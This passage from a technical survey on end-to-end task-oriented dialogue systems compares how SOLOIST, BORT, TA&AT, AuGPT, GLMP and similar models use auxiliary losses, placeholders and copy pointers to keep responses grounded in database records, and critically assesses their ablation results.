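Peng and colleagues therefore added a stage between GPT-2's general training and the final training on MultiWOZ. In this stage, they trained the model on about 36,000 task-oriented dialogues from the Schema and Taskmaster collections, which included belief states and database results. They left out dialogues resembling MultiWOZ to keep the test fair. Both this stage and the final one used $\mathcal{L}_B$ and $\mathcal{L}_R$, plus a third loss that trains the model to recognise mismatched belief states and responses.

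On MultiWOZ, SOLOIST had an inform rate of 85.5% and a success rate of 72.9%. DAMD, an earlier system built from recurrent networks, had rates of 76.4% and 60.4% and required dialogue-act labels. The gap is wider under the standard scoring scripts, for which *BORT* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists inform and success rates of 82.3% and 72.4% for SOLOIST and 57.9% and 47.6% for DAMD.

The extra pre-training mattered most when there were few MultiWOZ dialogues to learn from. The figures below are success rates.

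| Share of MultiWOZ training data | DAMD | SOLOIST without the extra stage | SOLOIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 80 dialogues) | 9.1% | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| 5% | 31.8% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 30.3% | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| 20% | 44.1% | 52.2% | 60.1% |

The stage added between 7 and 14 points, a large gain for a developer who can afford to label only 80 conversations. However, the version without it was trained on 36,000 fewer dialogues in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the belief-state labels and how much from training on more booking conversations.

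In another test, Peng and colleagues gave SOLOIST the correct belief state and database result. Its inform rate was 89.6% and its success rate 79.3%, about 4 and 6 points higher than when it had to predict the belief state itself. Belief-state errors seem to have lowered the scores surprisingly little, given that SOLOIST got the whole belief state right in only 53.2% of turns. Some of these errors are mistakes in the labels. Others disappear before they do any harm, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues observed SimpleTOD correcting earlier belief states as the conversation went on. About a fifth of the dialogues failed even with correct belief states, so better tracking of what the user wanted would not have fixed them.

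### What the benchmark results say about grounding

These scores are reasonable evidence that SOLOIST searches for the right venues and offers the right kinds of information, but weak evidence about grounding. The script checks the belief state and the placeholders, not the words between them. MultiWOZ also makes it hard to tell whether a system is using the database at all. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals also appear in the training or validation data, and that the test set contains no new slot values. They point out that a system could, in theory, memorise the whole database and bypass it.

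Peng and colleagues' human evaluation doesn't settle the matter either. Paid workers held 120 conversations with SOLOIST and judged 91.7% of them successful, compared with 68.3% for the winner of an earlier challenge. But Peng and colleagues don't report a separate success rate after checking the system's answers against the database. Such a check greatly lowered the success rate of AuGPT, which has a similar design.

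### Strengths and limits of placeholders

SOLOIST, SimpleTOD and Sequicity all write placeholders, which almost completely prevent one kind of invention. If the model writes "[name] serves [food] food" and the software fills the placeholders from a retrieved record, the user can't be sent to Casa Pilar, which isn't in the table. But the model still generates the surrounding words itself, and those can be wrong. If it writes "[name] is a cheap place with a terrace" when the user has asked only for Spanish food, the software might fill in Espana, which is moderately priced.

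Kulhánek and colleagues assume that the software can always turn placeholders back into values, and they found this almost always true on MultiWOZ. But the software can still fill in the wrong value. When several records match, it needs a rule for choosing one, and it has to keep to that choice. Otherwise it could recommend Taberna in one turn and give Espana's phone number in the next. Other researchers have had little chance to test such rules. Nekvinda and Dušek had the source code for 12 systems, and only four included scripts for filling in the values.

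The software that creates the placeholders also makes mistakes that end up in the training data. Nekvinda and Dušek show how different systems process a clerk's message about Cafe Jello Gallery, which has free entry. AuGPT's version leaves the gallery's name as ordinary text in the middle of the address, along with the word "free". A model trained on such responses can learn to write a venue's name and entrance fee without consulting any record. LAVA's version labels the gallery's postcode as a restaurant postcode, so the software could fill that placeholder from the wrong table. Nekvinda and Dušek found five styles of placeholder among 13 systems, and only 17.5% of the test responses containing slots were the same in all of them.

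Another limit is that the model receives the number of matching records but not their contents. Kulhánek and colleagues' derivation assumes that a response with placeholders doesn't depend on those contents, which is often but not always true. For example, a user might ask for Spanish food, and the query might return two restaurants, Taberna and Espana, which are both in the centre and differ only in price. The useful question is then "How much would you like to spend?", but a model that receives only `restaurant 2 matches` lacks the information to choose it. It might ask about the area instead, and the answer "the centre" wouldn't narrow the choice.

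If the user then asks which one is cheaper, the model can write "[name] is cheaper", but it cannot specify which name the software should insert. To compare records, the model must have them in its input, or a program must compare them and pass on the result.

### How one wrong slot misleads the user

Placeholders also do not protect against a wrong query. The table shows what can happen to the request for cheap Spanish food when the belief state contains one error.

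| Belief state | Records returned | Possible response | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, cheap | Taberna | "Taberna serves Spanish food." | None |
| Spanish | Taberna, Espana | "Espana serves Spanish food." | Espana is not cheap |
| Spanish, moderate | Espana | "Espana serves Spanish food." | Espana is not cheap |
| Lebanese, cheap | Beirut | "Beirut serves Lebanese food." | The user asked for Spanish |
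| Spanish, cheap, north | None | "Nothing matches your request." | Taberna matches it |

In every row, the response fits the query result, so training the model to follow the records more closely would not correct any of these errors.

This happens in real systems. In a conversation from Kulhánek and colleagues, a user books a train for one person and then asks for a restaurant table. AuGPT copies "people = 1" from the train booking into the restaurant booking and confirms the reservation without asking how many people will be eating. Sun and colleagues give an example from MinTL, an earlier system that uses the language model T5. The user wants information about Jesus College, but MinTL records "college" as the type of attraction instead of recording the name. It then asks which area the user would prefer, which would make sense if the user were looking for any college.

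### Labelling the user's words: MTTOD

MTTOD adds a task that makes the model identify the relevant words in the conversation. It is built on T5, with one encoder that reads the conversation and two decoders, one for the belief state and one for the action and response. A small classifier on top of the encoder assigns each input token to a slot or to none. If $s_i$ is the encoder's representation of token $i$, the probabilities are

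$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W s_i + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are trained weights. In "somewhere that does Spanish food", the classifier should label "Spanish" as a food and the other words as nothing. The correct labels come from matching known slot values against the text, so nobody has to annotate the conversations again. Cholakov and Kolev (2022), in *Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems with Response Selection as an Auxiliary Task*, give the full loss as

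$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{span}}$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Developers discard the classifier's output when the system is in use, because its only purpose is to improve the encoder during training.

The task covers only slots whose values people tend to state word for word: names, departure and arrival times, places of departure and destination, food, and type. It excludes price range, so this loss would not directly teach the model to detect "cheap".

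### Reconstructing the conversation: BORT

Sun and colleagues reasoned that if the belief state has lost part of the user's request, nobody could recover the request from it. BORT therefore learns to rebuild its own input. Let $C$ be the input at a given turn, consisting of the previous belief state, the previous response and the user's new message. Let $H_e$ be the encoder's internal representation and $H_b$ that of the belief-state decoder. The back-reconstruction loss is

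$$\mathcal{L}_{BR} = -\log P(C \mid H_e) - \log P(C \mid H_b)$$

If "cheap" is missing from $H_b$, the model can't reliably reproduce the user's message, and the loss rises. However, the model reconstructs the message from the decoder's internal representation, not from the belief state it writes. The representation could therefore preserve "cheap" while the written belief state, which is all the database receives, omits it.

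A second loss, for denoising, prepares the model for mistakes in earlier turns. Sun and colleagues delete or mask each token of the previous belief state or response with a probability of 0.15, and the model learns to restore what is missing. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_B + \mathcal{L}_R + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{BR} + 0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{DR}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{DR}$ is the denoising loss. Restoring the tokens seems to be essential. When Sun and colleagues masked 15% of the input tokens in an ordinary model without asking it to restore them, its combined score fell from 101.8 to 100.5.

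The BORT paper tested robustness by masking random parts of the correct belief state before the model wrote its response. BORT scored higher than the baseline, and its lead grew with the amount of masking. But the model can see where a value is masked and look for it in the user's message. A wrong value, such as "moderate" instead of "cheap", looks normal, so it is a harder and more realistic test.

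### Predicting slots and actions: TA&AT

Liu, Li and Feng (2024), in *TA&AT*, started from MTTOD's architecture and added four classification tasks for each turn of the conversation:

- **Slot types:** which slots the turn involves, such as food and price range.
- **Slot changes:** whether each slot's value is kept, changed, deleted or new.
- **Action types:** what the system does, such as giving information or offering to book.
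- **Response keywords:** which placeholders appear in the response.

When a user says, "Actually, make it Lebanese," the correct slot labels are "change" for food and "keep" for price range. The model predicts these labels from the difference between the encoder's representations of two successive turns, $\Delta T_t = T_t - T_{t-1}$. Liu and colleagues add the cross-entropy losses of all four tasks without weights.

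Their other change concerns the action that the model writes before its response. They noticed that the longer they trained, the more closely the response followed the action, even when the action was a poor one. This is a form of exposure bias, since in training the model had seen only correct actions. They therefore replaced some of the correct actions with similar wrong ones, a technique called scheduled sampling. The probability of keeping the correct action is

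$$p = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \exp(t/\mu)}$$

where $t$ increases during training and $\mu$ is a setting between 10 and 20. With $\mu = 10$, the model gets the correct action about 91% of the time at the start and less often later.

To find plausible wrong actions, Liu and colleagues write each action as a tree, with the domain at the top, action types below it and slots at the bottom. They count the edits $d$ needed to turn one tree into another and compute a similarity:

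$$s = \frac{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|) - d}{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|)}$$

If two six-node trees differ only in that one mentions an address and the other a phone number, their similarity is 5/6. The more similar an action is to the original, the more likely it is to replace it. After a replacement, the model still has to predict the clerk's original response, so it learns to rely more on the conversation when the action doesn't fit.

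### How much the extra losses help

All three systems have ablations, in which the researchers remove one part and train again. These are the results on MultiWOZ 2.0:

| System | Version | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | Full | 91.0 | 82.6 | 21.6 |
| MTTOD | Without token labelling | 90.4 | 81.9 | 21.3 |
| BORT | Full | 93.8 | 85.8 | 18.5 |
| BORT | Without back reconstruction | 92.0 | 84.4 | 18.1 |
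| BORT | Without denoising | 92.9 | 84.0 | 18.8 |
| BORT | Without either | 90.4 | 81.4 | 17.8 |
| TA&AT | Full | 93.6 | 83.6 | 20.7 |
| TA&AT | Without the four turn-level tasks | 92.9 | 83.3 | 19.8 |
| TA&AT | Without scheduled sampling | 93.4 | 83.5 | 19.7 |

BORT has the clearest gain. Its two training losses together raised the success rate by 4.4 points, or 44 more successful dialogues in a test set of 1,000. MTTOD's token labelling added only seven successful dialogues.

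Most of TA&AT's benefit is in BLEU. Removing scheduled sampling lowered the combined score by 1.10 points, 0.95 of them from BLEU. When Liu and colleagues removed the four classification tasks one at a time, the success rate rose each time, from 83.6% to 84.4% or 84.5%. They trained with a single random seed, so small differences in either direction could be noise. On MultiWOZ 2.2, the full system's success rate was 3.6 points higher than MTTOD's, a more substantial improvement, but no ablation shows which part produced it.

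If these losses work by improving the belief state, its accuracy should rise. With token labelling, MTTOD got the whole belief state right in 53.56% of turns, compared with 53.17% without it. BORT reached 54.0%, which Sun and colleagues compare with 51.2% for MinTL using the same T5 model. But their own baseline, with no reconstruction losses, had a combined score 6.3 points higher than MinTL's, so other differences between the systems may account for some of the gain in belief-state accuracy. TA&AT's ablation does not include belief-state accuracy.

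MTTOD originally had a combined score of 107.5 on MultiWOZ 2.1, and token labelling contributed 1.7 points of that. Scoring differences are large enough to hide an effect of that size. After MTTOD's scoring script was corrected, Cholakov and Kolev ran the system again and got 107.56, while Liu and colleagues list it at 106.22.

The labelling task seems to help more when a system moves to a new domain. In one test, MTTOD learned from dialogues in other domains and then from 100 dialogues in the new one. Token labelling raised its combined score from 61.8 to 82.1 for hotels and from 79.6 to 88.1 for restaurants, but only from 73.8 to 74.3 for taxis. Taxi bookings share most of their slots with train bookings, so the model had already seen many examples of them in training.

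## Training the model to detect mismatched states and responses

SOLOIST's two main losses train the model to write a belief state and a response. Its third loss, which Peng and colleagues call a contrastive objective, trains the model to recognise when either has come from a different conversation. Kulhánek and colleagues wrote in 2021 that auxiliary objectives like SOLOIST's had partly stopped language models from writing words unrelated to the database. They then designed a harder version for AuGPT.

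### The loss

Each training example joins the conversation $c$, the belief state $b$, the database state $d$ and the response $r$ into one sequence. With a probability of 50%, a program corrupts the example by swapping in material from elsewhere in the training data. SOLOIST has three kinds of negative sample and uses each a third of the time:

- a different belief state
- a different response
- a different belief state and a different response.

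GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the marker at the end of the sequence is the only token that can draw on all four parts. A small classifier takes the model's representation of this token and outputs $p$, the probability that the parts belong together. With $y = 1$ for an intact example and $y = 0$ for a corrupted one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

If the classifier outputs 0.9 for an intact example, the loss is 0.11. If it outputs 0.9 for a corrupted one, the loss is 2.30. (Peng and colleagues leave out the minus signs and maximise the result.)

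The classifier serves only to improve the system's responses. It shares a network with the response generator, so training it to detect a mismatch between the user's "cheap" and the belief state's "moderate" might also make the system less likely to make that mistake. The effect is indirect because the classifier evaluates a finished response, while the generator has to choose each word before the rest of the response exists.

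### One dialogue, corrupted each way

In this example, a user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant, and the database returns only Taberna. The database state is `restaurant 1 match` in every row below.

| Version | Belief state | Response | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | `restaurant { food = Spanish, price range = cheap }` | "[name] is a [price range] restaurant serving [food] food." | |
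| Random belief state | `train { day = Sunday, departure = Cambridge }` | Unchanged | A train search next to a restaurant count |
| Random response | Unchanged | "Your taxi is booked. The contact number is [phone]." | A taxi in a conversation about restaurants |
| Both random | `train { day = Sunday, departure = Cambridge }` | "What time would you like to leave?" | Trains, when the user asked about food |
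| Changed values (AuGPT only) | `restaurant { food = Lebanese, price range = moderate }` | Unchanged | The user said "cheap" and "Spanish" |

A classifier can detect all three random swaps from the change of topic. Such swaps are common because 4,621 of the 8,438 MultiWOZ training dialogues (55%) don't involve a restaurant, by Cholakov and Kolev's count. In the row with the random belief state, the classifier can detect the swap without using the conversation, since "train" doesn't match "restaurant". The program also mislabels some random swaps. It marks "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a mismatch whenever it is swapped in, although that response fits thousands of dialogues.

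More recent work shows that a classifier may be able to detect hallucinations with little use of the source text. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a DeBERTa model trained to detect hallucinations in HaluEval, a collection of artificially produced errors. Removing the source text from the test inputs lowered F1 on question answering only from 0.97 to 0.96, probably because many of the false answers were implausible on their own. On summaries, however, F1 fell by 24%, so artificial errors can't always be detected reliably without the source.

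Kulhánek and colleagues kept SOLOIST's swaps and added the change in the last row of the table, which gives every slot in the belief state a different valid value but keeps the domain the same. They apply one or more of the three changes to each corrupted example. If they replace both the belief state and the response, they take both from the same source, so the two match each other and the model can detect the corruption only by comparing them with the rest of the sequence.

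The changed values are much harder to detect, as Kulhánek and colleagues point out, because the topic is still restaurants. The response doesn't help, since "[name] is a [price range] restaurant serving [food] food" suits a moderate Lebanese restaurant just as well. The classifier has to compare the belief state with the user's words. The new corruption therefore mainly trains the model to record what the user asked for, which the belief-state loss already trains it to do.

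### AuGPT's ablation

Kulhánek and colleagues trained AuGPT with their own consistency task, with SOLOIST's version, and with neither. They tested each model on MultiWOZ 2.1 and in 1,000 conversations with a simulated user.

| Measure | AuGPT's task | SOLOIST's task | No such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulated user | 60.1 | 57.8 | 57.1 |
| Completed dialogues, simulated user | 89.4 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
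| Precision of informed entities, simulated user | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| Recall of informed entities, simulated user | 82.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Success, test set | 67.3 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Inform, test set | 83.5 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| BLEU, test set | 17.2 | 17.0 | 16.3 |

AuGPT's task raised the success rate by 3.0 points with the simulated user and 2.8 points on the test set. SOLOIST's task raised it by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively, and slightly lowered the inform rate and the share of completed dialogues.

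These differences are small, and Kulhánek and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor any measure of variance. With 1,000 conversations per version, sampling error alone means the 3.0-point gain in simulated success could be anywhere from about −1 to +7 points. The 3.0-point gain in completed dialogues is slightly less likely to be due to chance, but still borderline. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. The researchers also chose their final model because it had the highest simulated success rate of all the variants, so that score is probably somewhat inflated.

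None of these scores counts unsupported statements, either. Precision comes closest, because it falls when the system tells the simulated user things that the evaluation doesn't accept. It was highest without any consistency task and lowest with AuGPT's, a difference of 1.8 points. A system that volunteers true but unrequested details may also lose precision, so the drop doesn't show that the task caused more unsupported statements. Still, anyone citing this ablation as evidence of better grounding has to explain why the most relevant score fell. The ablation supports a more modest claim, that AuGPT's task probably helps the system finish a few more dialogues.

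Kulhánek and colleagues also tried two other classifiers, one for the user's intent and one for the system's action. Adding both lowered simulated success from 60.1% to 59.2% and test-set success from 67.3% to 66.2%, so the researchers left both out. They suggest that the model already learns to represent actions without separate training.

### A second group's result

Gao, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) provide some independent support for the gain in success. In *End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling with Semi-Structured Knowledge Management*, they reused AuGPT's task in SeKnow-PLM, another system based on GPT-2. SeKnow-PLM answers questions from documents such as customer reviews as well as from a database, so they tested it on a version of MultiWOZ with extra turns about such documents.

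| Measure | With the consistency task | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| Success | 71.9 | 69.3 |
| Whole belief state correct | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| Right document ranked first | 93.4 | 91.8 |

The 2.6-point gain in success is close to AuGPT's 2.8 points on its own test set. Two similar results from different groups are more convincing than either alone, although Gao and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this comparison either. The belief states also improved, as one would expect if the changed values mainly teach the model to track the user's request.

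Gao and colleagues also paid English speakers to rate whether responses agreed with the relevant database entries or documents. These ratings come much closer to measuring grounding than the success rate does. On ordinary turns, SeKnow-PLM scored 2.68 out of 3 and AuGPT scored 2.60, but both had been trained with the consistency task, and the raters did not score a version of SeKnow-PLM trained without it.

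### What SOLOIST tested

Peng and colleagues never reported a version of SOLOIST without the contrastive loss. They did vary the negative samples, with these results on MultiWOZ in 2020:

| Negative samples used | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 85.5 | 72.9 | 16.5 |
| Without those that replace only the belief state | 81.5 | 69.3 | 16.8 |
| Only those that replace both | 82.5 | 67.3 | 16.3 |

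They conclude that variety matters. That seems plausible, because the classifier can succeed without comparing the belief state with the response when neither belongs to the dialogue. However, the table doesn't show whether the loss improves the score, because it doesn't include a model trained without the loss, which might have scored 67% or 72%.

It is also odd that changing the mix of negative samples changed SOLOIST's success rate by 5.6 points, while adding SOLOIST's whole detection task to AuGPT changed AuGPT's by only 1.3. This may be because the two systems differ in their training data and other losses, or because of ordinary variation between training runs.

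### The errors that remained

Conversations between expert annotators and AuGPT give more direct evidence about grounding. The annotators found 61 errors in 50 of the 130 conversations and sorted the errors by type.

| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Value found in neither the database nor the conversation | 21 |
| Same value repeated in a list of choices | 6 |
| Booking made without all the necessary information | 5 |
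| Question about something the user had already answered | 5 |
| Wrong domain | 4 |
| Value that contradicts the database | 4 |
| Same slot given twice | 3 |
| Failed booking | 3 |
| Other | 10 |

Together with the four values that contradict the database, the invented values make 25 ungrounded statements among the 61 errors.

In one conversation, a user who has been asking about theatres says they now want a hotel. The system replies twice with more theatres, then offers nine hotels "in the north", though the user has never mentioned an area. The belief state at that point is `hotel { type = hotel } attraction { type = theatre }`, which contains no area either.

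Despite the errors, only 17 of the 130 conversations failed. The researchers think this is partly because their annotators were more determined than crowd workers to get past a mistake. The annotators attributed 30 errors and 10 of the 17 failures to the belief state. They attributed 21 errors but only two failures to the policy, which decides what to say next. A user may therefore believe an invented value even when the conversation counts as a success.

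All of these errors came from a system trained with the consistency task. Kulhánek and colleagues didn't examine errors from a version trained without it, so it is unclear how many invented facts the task prevented, if any. The 2021 challenge also lacked this comparison. AuGPT's success rate there dropped by 20.6 points once the organisers checked its answers against the database, but the effect of the task on that drop is unknown.

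### What the corrupted examples leave out

The most obvious omission is the database state. SOLOIST, AuGPT and SeKnow-PLM all corrupt belief states and responses, but none of them changes the database result by itself. Such an example would be easy to make from the Taberna dialogue:

- **Belief state:** `restaurant { food = Spanish, price range = cheap }`
- **Database state:** `restaurant no match`
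- **Response:** "[name] is a [price range] restaurant serving [food] food."

When the system offers a restaurant although the query found none, the topic is still right and the belief state still fits the request. The model can detect the mismatch only by noticing that the offer contradicts the query result, and this is the mistake a user would want the system to avoid. A random response swap can occasionally produce the same combination, but the swapped response will often be about something else, which makes it easy to reject.

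A small experiment by Kulhánek and colleagues suggests that this omission matters. On MultiWOZ 2.1, AuGPT got the whole belief state right in only 56.5% of turns. When it was given the correct match counts, its responses had a BLEU score of 17.6 whether it used its own belief states or the correct ones. Using the counts from its own queries lowered BLEU to 17.4. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't really need the belief state to write a response but does need the counts. If so, the consistency task corrupts the belief state, which the response barely depends on, but leaves the counts unchanged. The evidence is thin, since a difference of 0.2 in BLEU is tiny and BLEU is a poor measure of whether a response is right.

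Corrupting the counts would still not help the classifier detect most invented details, because the input contains the match count, `restaurant 1 match`, but not Taberna's record. If the model writes "Casa Pilar" as ordinary text, or writes that the restaurant has a terrace, the classifier has no name or description to compare it with. At best, it could learn that such phrases are unusual.

The classifier is also used only during training, so AuGPT sends its responses without checking $p$. A developer could generate several responses and reject any with a low $p$, but a classifier that has learned to spot mentions of taxis in restaurant conversations would probably accept a fluent restaurant recommendation with an invented phone number.

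### Response selection

In 2022, Cholakov and Kolev applied a similar idea to MTTOD, the T5 system that labels the user's words. Their first version pairs each conversation $c$ with the clerk's response $r$ and with a response $r'$ chosen at random from the corpus. T5's encoder processes both pairs, and a classifier learns to tell them apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{select}} = -\log p(\text{real} \mid c, r) - \log p(\text{random} \mid c, r')$$

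This loss is added to MTTOD's other losses with a weight of 0.5. The classifier's input includes neither the belief state nor the database result, so this version teaches the model which responses suit a conversation, but not which ones the database supports.

The second version replaces random responses with the model's own. This raises a technical problem, because a model normally writes by picking the most probable word at each position, and that choice has no useful gradient. The classifier's loss could not then affect the network that wrote the response. Cholakov and Kolev use the Gumbel-Softmax method instead, which adds random noise to the model's scores and converts them into weights:

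$$y_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_{ij} + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\log \pi_{ik} + g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the model's score for word $j$ at position $i$, and $g_j$ is the noise. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 4 to 0.8 during training, which concentrates the weight on fewer words. The classifier receives a single word at each position, but the gradient is calculated from these word weights, so it can reach the whole network.

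These are the results on MultiWOZ 2.1:

| System | Parameters | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTOD, T5-base | 360.9 million | 92.3 | 84.0 | 19.4 | 107.56 |
| MTTOD, T5-small | 102.2 million | 89.2 | 80.5 | 19.1 | 103.99 |
| T5-small, real or random | 102.2 million | 92.1 | 83.3 | 19.7 | 107.39 |
| T5-small, real or generated | 105.5 million | 93.5 | 84.7 | 19.2 | 108.34 |

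Training on either task brings the small model roughly level with a model more than three times its size. The success rate rose by 2.8 points with random responses and by 4.2 with generated ones, though Cholakov and Kolev also give only one result for each version.

The better of the two tasks gives its classifier only a response, without the conversation or any database record, so the classifier cannot check grounding. It is also unclear why the task helps. Cholakov and Kolev took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which the generator learns to fool the classifier, but their loss as written rewards the model for making its responses easier to distinguish from the clerks'. The inform and success rates still rose by several points, even though the task had no connection to the database. Similar gains from AuGPT's consistency task are therefore poor evidence that the consistency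 task improves grounding.

In the version with random responses, Cholakov and Kolev discard the classifier after training, so the system runs as fast as before. They suggest that future research could use the classifier to choose between responses.

### Mismatch classifiers since 2025

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still lists auxiliary tasks during fine-tuning as a way to reduce hallucination. Researchers also still train classifiers alongside language models, although the clearest recent example involves answering questions about documents rather than making bookings.

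In that example, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small detection network to a middle layer of a language model. For each word or part of a word that the model writes, the network estimates the probability that it is hallucinated. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the detection loss and $\lambda = 1$. The structure is the same as AuGPT's, with a classification loss added to a language-modelling loss, but the training examples are very different.

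Ridder and colleagues collected actual model errors instead of swapping parts between examples. They wrote questions about Wikipedia facts whose references were dated after 23 May 2024, too late for the four models they used to have learned the facts in training. About half the questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the rest only with similar but unhelpful passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked the unsupported words in the models' answers. A single annotator checked 100 answers and largely agreed with Gemini's markings (F1 of 95.4%).

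Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 56.98% to 13.29%, and it declined to answer 45.21% of the questions, close to the ideal of about 50%. Fine-tuning on correct answers without the detection network was less effective, both at recognising which questions were answerable and at avoiding hallucinations when the answer was available. That makes it more likely that the detection loss, rather than fine-tuning alone, was responsible. Unlike the AuGPT ablation, this comparison measures hallucination directly. However, Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and the improvement might be smaller for a current model that already declines unanswerable questions more often.

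Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and use a classifier to stop errors as they happen. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) study tool calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments. A wrong argument resembles a wrong slot value in a belief state. They had models make calls for tasks such as loan and calorie calculations, labelled each call by comparing it with a reference, and trained a small classifier on the model's last-layer representations. If the classifier flags a call as likely to be wrong, the software can block it, ask the user to confirm it or have the model try again.

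Healy and colleagues report that the classifier was 86% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for Qwen-7B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. Running the model several times and checking whether its calls agreed was more accurate, at 94% to 95%, but required more computation, since the classifier needs only the run that produced the call.

Another approach to task-oriented dialogue is to train a model on records of its own reasoning and tool use, so that it looks up information as it goes (*Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). With this training, Llama 3 8B matched or beat a Llama 3 70B system that had only examples and information in its prompt. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) relies on prompting alone.

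To use Ridder and colleagues' method for bookings, a developer would have to change the model's input as well as the training examples. Their detection network can compare an answer with the passages in the model's input. In a system like AuGPT, the equivalent input is `restaurant 1 match`, which doesn't show whether Taberna is cheap. The model would need the restaurant's record, and when several restaurants matched, it would also have to work out which record to use.

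## Auxiliary losses that teach the model which record to use

Some models, such as the network that Eric and colleagues built for in-car dialogues, take every database record as input, so their problem is picking the right one. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers designed several auxiliary losses to teach models to do this.

### Copying values, and mixing them up

These models store each database value at a memory position $i$, represented by a vector $m_i$. When the model needs a value, it forms a query vector $q$ from the conversation and the words written so far, then compares it with every position:

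$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top m_j)}$$

Researchers call these weights attention. They add up to 1, so a copy pointer can use them as probabilities for the next word:

$$P_{\text{copy}}(w) = \sum_{i:\ \text{value}_i = w} a_i$$

A model with a copy pointer can write "Taberna" even if the name never appeared in training, as long as it is in the table. *Global-to-Local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019) traces the idea in this field to a 2017 paper, which showed that generating replies with a simple copying step could outperform choosing from a list of stock replies.

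Copying makes invented names less likely, but the pointer selects each value separately, so it can combine values from different records. *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* gives an example in which a driver asks for the address of the gas station and the system replies, "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct." Valero is a real gas station, but the driver has no way to tell that the address belongs to a children's hospital.

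A reply is more likely to have such an error the more values it contains. If a pointer chose each value correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every value right in about 73% of replies with three values.

### Labelling the values a reply uses

Wu and colleagues tried to narrow the choice before the model writes anything. Their system, GLMP, works in four steps:

1. It stores the table as triples such as (Valero, distance, 4 miles), along with the words of the conversation.
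2. An encoder reads the conversation and gives each stored item a score between 0 and 1. These scores are the global pointer.
3. A decoder writes a sketch response such as "@poi is @distance away", where "poi" means point of interest.
4. At each tag, a local pointer attends to the stored items, scaled by their global scores, and copies one value. It cannot copy from the same position twice.

The sketch resembles a delexicalised response, except that the network itself fills the gaps.

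The auxiliary loss trains the global pointer. The label $g_i^*$ is 1 if value $i$ occurs in the human assistant's reply and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\sum_i \big[g_i^* \log g_i + (1-g_i^*)\log(1-g_i)\big]$$

where $g_i$ is the model's score. A program can create these labels by matching text, so nobody has to annotate anything. For the reply "Valero is 4 miles away", it labels "Valero" and "4 miles" as 1 and Valero's address as 0.

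However, the labels mark matching values without identifying which record they belong to. In Wu and colleagues' example table, a café called Coupa and a restaurant called Panda Express are both 2 miles away. If the assistant says "Coupa is 2 miles away", both copies of "2 miles" get the label 1. The local pointer has its own loss, whose target is the last matching position. If the system stores the rows in the order shown, the pointer learns to take Coupa's distance from Panda Express's row. The reply is correct only because the two distances are equal.

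On the in-car dialogues, the best version of GLMP had an entity F1 of 59.97, compared with 33.4 for Mem2Seq, an earlier copying model. Human judges rated its replies 4.15 out of 5 for appropriateness, against 3.89 for Mem2Seq and 4.6 for the human assistants. Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler version with and without the global pointer:

| Version | In-car dialogues, entity F1 | bAbI, changing a request | bAbI, full dialogues |
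|---|---|---|---|
| With the global pointer | 57.25 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Without it | 45.78 | 91.7% | 92.4% |

The bAbI columns show the share of correct replies in simulated restaurant dialogues containing values that were not in the training data. Removing the pointer made the in-car results much worse but slightly improved the results on full bAbI dialogues. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pointer may favour some values too strongly.

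They also say the ablation shows the benefit of the auxiliary loss. But they removed the whole global pointer, not just its loss, so the 11.5-point drop measures the effect of removing both. A global pointer trained only through the loss on the reply might have done nearly as well.

### Restricting a reply to one record

KB-Retriever, the system from the paper with the Valero example, prevents mixing more directly by choosing one row before it writes the reply. A small network scores every row against the conversation, and the system keeps only the row with the highest score. As it writes, it then chooses among the columns of that row:

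$$v_i = t_i\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the score for the column containing cell $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the cell is in the chosen row and 0 otherwise. The score $v_i$ affects how likely the model is to copy the cell. If the model picks Valero's row, the hospital's address gets no support. But if it picks the hospital's row, it can give a consistent answer about the wrong place.

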